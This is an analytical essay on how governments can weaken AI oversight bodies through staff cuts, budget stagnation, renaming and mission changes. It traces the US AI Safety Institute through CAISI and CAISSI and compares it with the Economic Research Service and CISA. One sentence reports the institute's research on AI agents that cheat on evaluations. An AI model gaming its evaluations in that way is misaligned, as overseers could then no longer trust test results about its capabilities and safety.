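# Politicization and Purging of AI Oversight Bodies as a Scenario Variable

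## AI oversight bodies and how they can be weakened without repealing a law

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, monitors, sets standards for or regulates artificial intelligence systems. Most are only a few years old. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and several other governments followed. These bodies need staff who can tell whether a model would help someone write malware or grow a pathogen, computing power to run the tests, and access to private companies' models. A government can withdraw any of these, or let them run down, without changing the law, leaving the body legally intact but unable to do its work.

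### Evaluators and regulators

Oversight bodies differ in what they can make a company do. An evaluator tests a model only if the developer agrees to give it access, then reports the results to the developer, to other parts of government or to the public. It cannot force a developer to take part. A regulator can compel a company to cooperate. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. The US institute and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, are both evaluators.

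An evaluator's main service is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and they share unreleased models with people they consider competent and discreet. An evaluator with mediocre staff therefore has very little influence over developers, unlike a regulator, which can still fine them.

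The executive branch created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that assigned the Department of Commerce tasks on AI testing and standards. Within days, the department announced that it would set up AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency, and in February 2024 it named the institute's first leaders. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Congress passed no law creating the institute or defining its duties, though members have introduced bills to establish it in law.

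Because of this origin, the institute could be set up and changed quickly. President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute continued because the department could choose whether to keep it. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The first change required only an announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* listed CAISI's tasks and kept it inside NIST. It also kept the old method of voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security.

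When Congress has written an agency's duties into law, a court can at least compare what the agency does with what the law requires. AISI had no statutory duties of its own. NIST does have statutory duties on AI standards, but they are broad and would still apply if any testing institute closed. On the other hand, one administration created AISI without asking Congress, so it is hard to say why the next should need to ask before changing it.

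### Structural deregulation

In *Structural Deregulation*, the American law professors Freeman and Jacobs (2021) coined that term for undermining an agency's ability to carry out its legal mandate while the mandate stays in force. They distinguish it from substantive deregulation, in which an administration repeals a rule, shifts enforcement priorities or reads an agency's powers more narrowly. Structural deregulation targets the agency's staff, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. A president can leave posts empty and run the agency without a permanent head, sideline its experts, move its resources to other work, assign it busywork, or disparage it in public until good people stop applying.

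Outsiders tend to miss these steps because each is small and has an innocent explanation. An administration that wants to rescind a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons, so opponents know what is happening and when, but it can leave a directorship vacant without publishing a proposal. According to Freeman and Jacobs, the damage becomes clear only as the steps add up.

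The courts offer limited help. The Constitution obliges the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but it is unclear whether a judge could order any remedy if a president lets an agency decay. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, does not generally reach the president. It also exempts matters of agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements, and rules about an agency's internal organization from notice and comment. Other statutes protect civil servants, regulate temporary appointments to vacant posts and forbid presidents to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, but Freeman and Jacobs think presidents can work around all of them.

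Losing a team is also harder to reverse than losing a rule. A new administration can restore a rule by much the same procedure its predecessor used to remove it, but to restore a team it has to find the people, persuade them that the job will last, and wait while they learn to work together. This takes time the administration meant to spend on governing.

Freeman and Jacobs trace the practice to Richard Nixon, who impounded funds (refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated), and to Ronald Reagan, whose administration deliberately left some agencies understaffed. *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (Lewis 2009) describes how both presidents handled personnel. Nixon began by letting cabinet secretaries choose their own subordinates. When that did not produce the responsiveness he wanted, he built up a rival bureaucracy in the White House, and after the 1972 election he replaced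 existing appointees with loyalists and placed more loyalists deep inside the agencies. Reagan used the wider appointment powers in a 1978 civil service law, along with reorganizations, program cuts and vacancies, to change the ideological make-up of the senior ranks, and Lewis judges that he at least partly succeeded.

Freeman and Jacobs regard the first Trump administration as perhaps the most extreme recent example. That administration moved the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, and only 23 percent of the existing staff accepted reassignment, according to the University of Utah College of Law's *Shrinking the federal workforce will not promote permitting efficiency*. The bureau was also under a hiring freeze, so the move was not the only cause of its staff shortage. The Department of Agriculture lost experienced staff in the same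 way when it sent its Economic Research Service to Kansas City. The service had rebuilt its staff by 2022, Mervis (2025) reports in *Experts Uprooted*, but the move hurt morale and changed what the service researched and how much it produced, which a headcount would not show.

An agency can decline without any president intending it. In *Deconstructing the Administrative State*, Lewis (2019) finds that agencies were weakened in two ways during the first Trump term, through targeted executive action and through managerial neglect, and he argues that neglect has a long bipartisan history. Members of Congress want reelection, and voters give them no credit for problems that never arise. In his words, "Successful agency management does not produce a press release." Committees therefore examine agencies mostly after something has gone wrong. From the 1980s, both parties also embraced management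 ideas that promised better results at lower cost, because they believed the bureaucracy was bloated. An AI testing institute is vulnerable to such neglect because the best result of its work is that an accident does not happen.

Republican presidents have used structural deregulation more than Democratic ones. Freeman and Jacobs add that a president of any party could use the same tools to disable an agency, and this seems right. A president hostile to the military or to immigration enforcement could also leave posts in those agencies empty.

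In February 2025, Freeman and Jacobs (2025) wrote in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* that the second Trump administration had already gone well beyond what they had imagined, but that they might have been too gloomy about judges. Within weeks, federal courts had temporarily blocked a freeze on domestic spending, paused a mass resignation offer to civil servants and suspended the firing of staff at USAID, the foreign aid agency. Whether such orders save an agency depends on timing. In Statecraft's *The Strongman Presidency*, an interview with the political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell, Moe complains that the Supreme Court has often let cuts proceed during litigation, so that little is left to protect by the time it ends. His interviewer objects that the courts did force the administration to release foreign aid and science money. They can both be right,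 because a court can order a payment far more easily than it can order experts to come back.

The concept fits AISI imperfectly. Freeman and Jacobs object on constitutional grounds that a president who disables an agency overrides Congress, which gave the agency its job. Congress did not give AISI its job, so their description of the tactics applies to it, but the charge of defying the legislature mostly does not. The legal obstacles to weakening an institute of this kind are even weaker than those Freeman and Jacobs found inadequate.

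### Neutral competence and responsiveness

Much of the dispute over such measures is about what counts as "politicization", which reflects an old argument about what civil servants are for. One tradition in American public administration favors neutral competence, in which career officials hired on merit give expert and candid advice, then carry out whatever policy the elected leaders choose. The rival ideal is responsiveness, which holds that an expert official who is slow to do what the elected government wants is failing at the job.

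Moe's essay "The Politicized Presidency" (1985) makes the best-known case that presidents will choose responsiveness. As Lewis summarizes the argument, the public holds the president responsible for the performance of the whole government, including agencies he barely controls. He inherits most of their structure and cannot easily redesign it, so he changes what he can. He draws decisions into the White House, which Moe calls centralization, and puts his own appointees into the agencies, which Moe calls politicization. Moe expected presidents of both parties to respond to these incentives in this way, and did not treat it as a sign of bad character.

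Political scientists who follow Moe use "politicization" to mean only the placing of appointees. For AI testing, a broader definition works better, in which politicization means replacing professional criteria with political ones in an agency's staffing, tasks or findings. Even if an institute's staff were all career scientists, its results could still be politicized if someone chose which ones to release based on whom they would embarrass.

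There is a democratic case for political control, since voters can remove a president but not a laboratory director. The Claremont Institute's *Government by the Unelected* presents the second Trump administration's program as an effort to return power from unelected bureaucrats and judges to the elected branches. Lewis, a critic of heavy politicization, grants that appointees can also bring change to an agency that has become set in its ways. And some of an AI evaluator's work involves value judgments. Expertise alone cannot settle whether scarce testing time should go to biological weapons, biased outputs or foreign models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Someone who doubts that this describes AISI's work can still accept that an elected government may set its own testing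 priorities.

The case is weaker where it relies on claims that civil servants are disloyal. The White House and senior officials have certainly clashed over ideology, but there is less evidence that officials act on those disagreements. Hugh Heclo's 1977 study *A Government of Strangers* concluded that bureaucratic sabotage was common, but Brookings' *Why Not the Best?* points out that Heclo offered no systematic evidence for this.

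Lewis doubts that politicization works for the president who uses it. He notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had two to three times as many political appointees as other agencies its size, and that reviews by academics, Congress and the press found that this structure had made it less competent and eventually harder to control. He attributes politicization partly to patronage, since presidents also have campaign workers to reward. Under George W. Bush, between 2000 and 2004, the appointed share of managers rose by about six percentage points in liberal agencies, where a Republican president would most want control, two points in conservative agencies and one point in moderate ones. If presidents sought only control, we would not expect a larger rise in conservative agencies than in moderate ones, though the difference is small.

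*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) combines a survey of federal executives with more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies. It defines capacity as the expertise, experience and teamwork an agency needs to produce policy, and control as the ability to direct that capacity toward one's preferred policies. Agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules whether or not the president had firm control over them, so a president gains little from controlling an agency that lacks capacity. Tight control may also reduce capacity by making it harder for an agency to hire experienced people. In the Statecraft interview, Howell says that staff who work under loyalists also have less reason to develop their own expertise.

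Bednar studied rulemaking, and AISI and its successors make no binding rules, so the result applies to them only by analogy. The analogy probably understates the problem, because people who can evaluate frontier models can usually find better-paid work at the companies that build them. A government that wants a compliant testing institute may therefore end up with one that has few testers. This would hurt the government's own aims, including the tests of foreign models that the Commerce Department assigned to CAISI.

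### Policy, capacity and independence

Arguments about AI oversight often confuse changes of policy with losses of capacity or independence. If a new government tells its institute to stop studying bias in lending software and concentrate on biological weapons, that is a change of policy. Elections are supposed to produce such changes, and the institute may be as good at its work as before. If half the people who can run a biological weapons evaluation leave and nobody replaces them, the institute has lost capacity, even if its official mission is unchanged. If the staff and money stay but a political appointee must approve every finding before it is released, the institute has lost independence. Its tests may still be excellent, but readers cannot know whether they are seeing all the results or a selection.

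Critics of an administration often call the first of these a purge, and its defenders often describe the second as a new set of priorities. Freeman and Jacobs do not count ordinary swings in policy and enforcement as structural deregulation, and they say they do not object to downsizing as such. Their 2025 article lists things any incoming president may properly do, such as filling the nearly 4,000 political posts at the top of the executive branch, pausing pending regulations for review and proposing civil service reform. The categories do overlap. Specialists hired for one mission may leave when a new government assigns another, so a legitimate change of policy can reduce an agency's capacity without anyone intending it.

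Governance capacity, in the sense of what a state can actually do about AI, is wider than capacity in Bednar's sense. It has four parts:

- Technical skill and resources: the staff, computing power, money and model access to find out what a system can do. Bednar's expertise, experience and teamwork all belong here.
- Independence: the freedom to reach a finding that the government or a developer will dislike.
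- Authority to act: the legal power to demand information, order changes or stop a release.
- Public disclosure: whether people outside government learn what the testers found.

A state's AI oversight can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A regulator may have the authority to demand a safety report but no staff who can judge whether the report is any good. A skilled institute that reports only to ministers may protect the public reasonably well for as long as the ministers want it to. The US institute never had authority to compel developers, so anything it has lost or gained since 2025 must be in skill and resources, independence or disclosure, and a search for repealed laws would miss changes in all three.

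Writers often explore the future of AI through a set of scenarios that start from the same present and diverge. A scenario variable is an uncertain factor that differs between these scenarios, such as the pace of technical progress or the number of leading developers. The state of a country's AI oversight body can be one. Its value should record how much of each part of governance capacity the body still has, because recording only whether the body exists might not distinguish the scenarios.

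## Cutting money and staff

The most direct way to weaken an AI oversight body is to reduce its staff and budget. Many such measures apply to a whole department or the entire civil service, so an AI testing team can lose staff under a policy that nobody designed with AI in mind.

### How an agency loses people

A hiring freeze is often the earliest step because it requires no decision about any particular employee. President Trump ordered one for the civilian government on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Under a freeze, nobody replaces the people who retire or change jobs each year. Low hiring alone can shrink an agency quickly. In fiscal year 2018, the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service hired 9 people and lost about 34, according to *Agency Relocations* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.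 The service's permanent full-time staff fell from 317 to 273 in the three years to September 2018. The department announced its plan to move the service out of Washington only in the last two months of that period, so the move explains little of the decline.

Probationary employees are the easiest federal staff to lay off. New employees serve a trial period, usually of one or two years, during which they have few rights to appeal a dismissal. Laying them off hits young organizations hardest because more of their staff are new. AISI got its first leaders in February 2024, so a year later most of the people it had hired from outside government were probably still on probation. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the staff union at the National Science Foundation accused managers of illegally reclassifying some permanent employees as probationary before a round of layoffs.

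Buyouts pay people to resign. In early 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal personnel policy, offered to let employees resign and keep their pay and benefits through September, in what became known as the "fork in the road" offer. Critics questioned whether it was legal, but about 75,000 employees reportedly accepted. The union at the National Science Foundation heard that around 120 people there had taken the offer, which would have removed almost another tenth of that agency's workforce. A manager who lays people off can try to keep the best ones, but in a buyout the employees decide, and those confident of finding another job give up the least by leaving.

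An administration can also try to cut an oversight body's funding. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut $325 million from NIST, AISI's parent agency. Its stated reason, according to the government technology site MeriTalk, was that NIST had funded awards for curricula advancing "a radical climate agenda." A House subcommittee rejected the cut and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million. If Congress refuses to cut funding, a president can still try to withhold the money, as Nixon did. Even a failed proposal can do some damage, because employees who read that their budget may shrink have a reason to look for other work.

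Relocating an agency makes employees choose between moving and resigning. When the Agriculture Department sent the Economic Research Service to Kansas City in 2019, staff had about four months to decide. The official purpose was to bring the service closer to farmers, attract staff and save money. But Mick Mulvaney, then Trump's chief of staff, joked that the move was also "a wonderful way to streamline government," according to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*.

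All of these measures also encourage employees who were never targeted to leave. A colleague's dismissal or a rumor of relocation makes the job look less secure, and employees with good outside offers can leave soonest. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the people the government needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. So a testing team that loses a quarter of its staff this way may lose considerably more than a quarter of its skill.

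### Why small technical teams lose more than their headcount

In a team of 20 or 30 specialists, one or two people often cover a whole subject. If the only biologists leave, the team cannot run biological evaluations, however many cyber experts remain.

GAO's audit includes detailed figures on a case of this in agricultural research funding. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture moved to Kansas City with the Economic Research Service, and in fiscal 2019 it lost seven of its eight budget staff, who made up between 2 and 3 percent of its workforce. By March 31, 2020, it had not made a first payment on any of its 454 formula grants to states and universities. In the three previous years, between a third and nearly all of these grants had received a payment by that date. The agency borrowed five budget specialists from a sister agency and hired replacements, and the payments went out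 about two months late.

An AI evaluator is probably harder to replace than a budget analyst. Much of what an evaluator knows is unwritten, and newcomers have to learn it by working beside experienced colleagues. This includes how to get a model to show the full extent of an ability and how to tell whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in the test software. If the experienced evaluators leave before the newcomers arrive, the newcomers have to work this out again.

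Some of the work also requires a security clearance. A background investigation can take months, and the new hire cannot see classified results until it ends. This delay has mattered more since June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary classified testing of advanced models.

Losing staff can also weaken the trust on which voluntary testing depends. When a tester resigns, the agency's agreement with the company remains in place, but the working relationship may be lost, and the replacement has to build a new one while asking for sensitive access.

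### NIST and CISA since 2025

In February 2025, AISI seemed about to lose most of its staff. On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said all of NIST's probationary employees expected to be fired, and described AISI as "gutted." Fortune (2025) added that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and concluded that AISI was "effectively done for."

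The dismissals that followed were much smaller than predicted. On March 3, NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about 2 percent of its staff. Sources told Axios (2025) that 42 of them worked in the offices that administer the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. If this is right, the March dismissals did not include AISI's testers. Both the prediction and the later report rest on anonymous sources, but the later report deserves more weight because it describes something that had already happened.

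The institute's other losses are poorly documented. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it "has experienced departures," without giving a number. By then the institute had become CAISSI and had changed directors repeatedly. In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If those three stop supervising tests, the center loses some of its most experienced people, even though they remain in government.

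In July 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described the body, then still called CAISI, as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety. This evidence fits a small body that lost an unknown number of people but kept a capable core. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that the institute was gutted in 2025, a prediction that writers still sometimes repeat as fact.

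The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks and infrastructure, suffered far more. By June 2026 the administration had cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed to take another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal institute that is often critical of the administration, judges that cuts of this kind wiped out decades of expertise. The administration says CISA had strayed from protecting networks into policing online speech. Even if that is true, it is troubling that the government then gave CISA a difficult new technical job after removing many of the people who might have done it. The June 2026 order made CISA jointly responsible, with the Treasury and the National Security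 Agency, for setting up the classified tests of AI models, and according to the Brennan Center it does not explain how CISA will find the staff.

### The institute's budget

Published figures for the institute's 2026 funding differ in whether they include a loan. Congress allotted the institute $10 million for fiscal 2026, the figure given by the Associated Press and in a letter to the House appropriations committee from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the budget raised (ARI, 2026). Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, which Transformer spreads over two years. The loan is from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government.

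The loan is probably an award from the Biden years. In July 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the fund, announced $10 million for AISI's testing work (*Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024). The amount and recipient match, though neither GSA nor Transformer connects the two. Either way, the extra $5 million a year is temporary, and only the other $10 million comes from the annual budget.

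The same difference explains most of the disagreement about the gap with UK AISI. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two outlets seem to compare nearly the same British budget with different American ones. Exchange rates or different budget years could account for the rest.

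Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. By its figures, UK AISI also spends up to twice as much per employee. I expect computing power and outside research account for much of the difference.

FedScoop reports that the American institute's regular budget stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through 2026, while the models it tests became far more capable. Congress ignored the request to cut the appropriation for NIST as a whole and raised it from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026, according to ARI, with up to $55 million of that for AI research and measurement. The institute got no share of NIST's increase of almost 60 percent. Anyone who tracks only cuts will miss this sort of decline, in which a body's resources stay the same while its job grows.

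### A measured case: the Economic Research Service

Nobody has published a before-and-after study of an AI institute that lost its staff. The best substitute is GAO's audit of the Economic Research Service, because GAO had personnel records and publication counts from before and after the service's 2019 move. The service employs mostly economists, who study farming, food and rural life for officials and the public.

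The department expected 253 of the service's 329 positions to move. An estimated 121 permanent full-time employees left in fiscal 2019 alone, and by July 2020 only about 150 remained. GAO counted staff at the end of each fiscal year (September 30), so its figures miss that low point, but they show who left and who returned.

| End of fiscal year | Permanent full-time staff | More than two years at the service | Economists | Managers and supervisors |
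|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 229 | 165 | 32 |
| 2019 | 210 | 177 | 131 | 27 |
| 2020 | 193 | 88 | 129 | 20 |
| 2021 | 246 | 83 | 168 | 31 |

As staff numbers fell, the number of research reports and journal articles dropped by about half, according to Federal News Network's *USDA has recovered from attrition, but new research staff is less diverse*. The service's short-term outlook reports on commodity markets held steady because a statute requires them and managers put them first. If an AI institute had no statutory duties, its managers would have to decide for themselves which tests to drop.

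Officials told GAO that the loss of managers slowed rebuilding because too few were left to make hiring decisions. The service still hired 71 people in fiscal 2020 and 66 in fiscal 2021, and few of its remaining staff left. By June 2022 it had 285 permanent full-time employees, more than before the move. In an interview with Federal News Network, GAO's Steve Morris credited the recovery in staffing to direct hiring authority (which lets an agency skip some of the usual steps) and remote work, which the department allowed more freely after the pandemic began. In fiscal 2021, the number of research reports was back to roughly its earlier level.

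The service's headcount and output recovered in two to three years, but its staff remained much less experienced. The share who had been there for more than two years fell from 84 percent at the end of fiscal 2018 to 34 percent three years later. The number of reports doesn't measure whether the new ones were as good, and some of those published in 2021 may have drawn on work that departed staff had begun, since a research report can take two years to finish.

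According to GAO, the department had claimed the move would save taxpayers more than $300 million over 15 years. The department's analysis assumed that no employees would leave because of the move. GAO's Lawrance Evans told Federal News Network that leaving out the cost of lost knowledge, hiring, training and lower productivity may have made the savings estimate unreliable. The department also set no performance measures for the move, so it had no good way to tell whether the move had achieved its aims.

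### How long a small team takes to recover

The following example is invented, and it shows why losing people is usually faster than replacing them. Suppose an AI testing team of 40 loses 35 percent of its staff each year for two years and hires nobody. It shrinks to 26 and then to 17. A new government then lets it hire 10 people a year, and the annual loss falls to a more ordinary 15 percent. Each year's staff is 85 percent of the previous year's, plus 10:

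- after one year of rebuilding, about 24
- after two years, about 31
- after three years, about 36
- after four years, about 41

So two years of losses take four years to repair, which is a full presidential term. The team of 41 is also less experienced than the original 40. If veterans leave at the same rate as everyone else, only about 9 of the original members remain at the end.

The result depends heavily on hiring. A team that loses 15 percent of its staff a year needs six new people a year to stay at 40. If it can find only five, it levels off at about 33 and never gets back to its old size. The Economic Research Service recovered faster than the invented team because it lost a smaller share of its staff and few people left afterwards. An AI institute that competes with private laboratories for staff could easily do worse than either.

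### Small teams and duplicated work

Defenders of cuts can reasonably reply that a small team of excellent people can do better work than a large mediocre one. The Kansas City moves give this some support. At the end of fiscal 2021, 79 percent of the staff at the National Institute of Food and Agriculture had been there for two years or less. Yet the agency processed the competitive grant proposals submitted in fiscal 2020, most of which it handled in 2021, faster than those of any of the previous five years. Officials said that many things affect processing times, so the new staff may not deserve all the credit, but their inexperience clearly did not cripple the agency. But newcomers probably learn to process grants much sooner than they learn to test a frontier model for hidden abilities.

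The direct evidence on the American institute, CAISI, is thinner. Transformer looked at the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI's talent did not make up for its size, but the comparison is weak because companies choose which findings to publish, and CAISI may have reported its own privately. A team with less than a third of the staff will also cover fewer models and fewer kinds of risk, even if each of its tests is just as good.

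The other defense is that cuts remove duplication. Some AI testing overlaps. UK AISI examines many of the same American models, the two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, and other US agencies now have testing duties of their own. If a second team only repeats the first team's work, closing it saves money and loses little.

The Economic Research Service's research output fell by about half when the staff left, which suggests that their work was not duplicated elsewhere. The first Trump administration, which ordered the move, began refilling the posts within a year, so it probably did not consider them superfluous. Kratsios told the House committee that the AI institute "can certainly benefit from more resources," so he apparently does not consider it redundant either. The overlap with UK AISI is a poor reason for the United States to have a smaller institute, since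 Washington would then depend for its knowledge of American models on a foreign government whose priorities could change at any time.

Careful cuts do less harm than careless ones. If the reports are accurate, NIST spared every technical employee in its March 2025 dismissals and kept some CHIPS staff because money was still going out to companies. CISA, by contrast, lost a third of its people and nearly all of its senior career officials. Both happened under the same administration, so a government's general attitude to the civil service is not enough to predict what will happen to a particular team of testers.

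## Renaming an institute and changing its mission

A government can redirect an institute's testing team by giving the institute a new name and new tasks, without dismissing anyone or cutting the team's budget. The same people then do different work in the same agency and on the same legal basis.

A new mission can change what an institute tests, because an evaluator always has more tests it could run than staff to run them. If the task list includes chemical weapons and omits discrimination, a manager who wants to test for discrimination has to justify it, and may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. A new list can also change whom the institute serves. If its testers work for the industry instead of the public, they have less reason to publish a flaw they find in a model and may tell only the developer. The name matters more to outsiders such as job applicants, universities and foreign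 institutes, who know little about the institute's internal plans and use its name to guess whether it would welcome their work.

A new name may also protect an institute. Fortune reported that Howard Lutnick praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing in early 2025, when others expected the administration to shut AISI down. Renaming it could let him keep the testers and still announce that a Biden-era body was gone. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits what happened to the team.

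### The institute's tasks before and after June 2025

AISI's original mission was broad. According to ASME's *NIST Launches AI Safety Consortium*, it was to evaluate the "capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts" of AI with other agencies and to align its testing methods with those of allied countries. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, emphasized reducing the risks of models and watermarking AI-generated content so that people can identify it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements that August, NIST announced that AISI would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies' models.

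On June 3, 2025, the Department of Commerce gave the renamed institute, CAISI, six tasks. They differ from AISI's work mainly as follows.

| | AISI, 2023 to early 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Safety risks and impacts in general, including synthetic content | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Models | New models from American developers | American and "adversary" models, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
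| Industry | Voluntary testing agreements | The same, plus a role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government |
| Other countries | Shared testing methods with allies | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and secure US dominance of international standards |

The word "demonstrable" favors dangers that a test can show. Testers can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot so easily show that a future model would escape human control. But the words "such as" leave the list open, and the institute has moved closer to the subject of loss of control as the evidence has grown. It has published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Under its latest name, CAISSI, it also issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models, according to NIST.

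CAISI's job of resisting foreign regulation can conflict with its job of testing models. If it found that a leading American model gave substantial help with cyberattacks, publishing the result would help users protect themselves, but it would also give foreign regulators an argument for the stricter rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. In the department's defense, NIST has long had the job of promoting American industry and still earned a reputation for sound measurement. But few of NIST's measurements could embarrass a major American company as much as a bad result for the company's best AI model.

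The phrase "primary point of contact" is easy to overinterpret. AISI also depended on the companies' goodwill, and a developer may reasonably prefer to deal with one office instead of several. CAISI has also taken on work for the government as a customer, signing an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies buy.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, gave CAISI more work of the same kind. According to NIST, Trump used the plan to direct the institute to work with leading American developers. The plan also called on CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. A few months later, CAISI published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that included a test for such talking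 points, so the institute still studied misleading political content, but only from Chinese models.

### The words in partners' agreements

NIST does some of its AI research with outside organizations, which sign a cooperative research and development agreement to contribute expertise, data or models. In November 2023 it invited organizations to join an AI Safety Institute Consortium, and more than 280 did. NIST asked for expertise in areas including "responsible AI" and the study of how AI systems interact with society.

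NIST changed its instructions to these partners in March 2025, three months before the institute got its new name. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, cites a Wired report that NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST also told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness."

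The phrase "ideological bias" echoed an executive order that Trump had signed in January. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Trump signed another order in July, banning federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House was also planning to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal AI guidelines.

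Researchers can test a model for discrimination and for partisan bias in much the same way. They might give it two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or two questions that differ only in a politician's party, and compare the answers. NIST could therefore keep its ability to study bias when it changed which kind its partners should look for. But a test for partisan bias does not help a person whom lending software treats unfairly.

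Defenders of the change can answer that the old terms had political content too, since people disagree about what fairness requires. Smith's title expresses the opposite view, that bias in AI is a scientific matter. Both have a point, since researchers can measure how a model's answers differ between two groups but cannot determine by measurement which differences are unfair. But the defenders' answer gives no reason for removing "AI safety" as well.

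The consortium kept its old name until May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the adoption of American AI. NIST also dropped the words "trustworthy" and "responsible" from the stated purpose of the consortium's research. In the Federal Register (2023), NIST sought techniques and metrics "to promote development of trustworthy AI and its responsible use." The matching sentence in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, ends "to promote the development and use of AI."

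Existing members had to sign an amended agreement that limits their public statements about the consortium to a paragraph that NIST wrote, which gives the aim as "innovative and secure" AI. NIST also wants to review and clear drafts of members' op-eds. Some of these restrictions have an ordinary purpose, since a company might otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement. But that concern is a poor reason to clear op-eds, and members who disagree with the new direction may find it harder to say so.

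The consortium's planned research changed less than the wording used to describe it. One of its six task groups will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Another, which has "bias" in its name, will study misinformation and faulty reasoning with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The work is meant to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so the consortium will still study these subjects, but for a different user.

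NIST also said that it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security and expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. Apparently much of the work had lapsed. If so, the interruption probably did more harm than the new vocabulary, and it affected one of the administration's own top priorities for CAISI.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

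The institute's next name came from a policy that covered the whole executive branch. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on September 29, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official documents, as far as the law permits. Trump's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term was adopted. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the order in full, attributes the change to the public's growing dislike of AI and cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

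Agencies complied quickly. By the next day, NIST's topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. CAISI had become CAISSI by October 12, when CNA used the new name. According to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), NASA drew up a four-phase schedule that runs into December and includes a software change it expects to disrupt connections between systems.

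CAISSI's tasks hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the department's six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI." The only other notable difference is that the center now works with "NIST staff," where the earlier text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In November 2026 CAISSI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone with a task, such as planning a cyberattack, and evaluators were measuring it long before the order.

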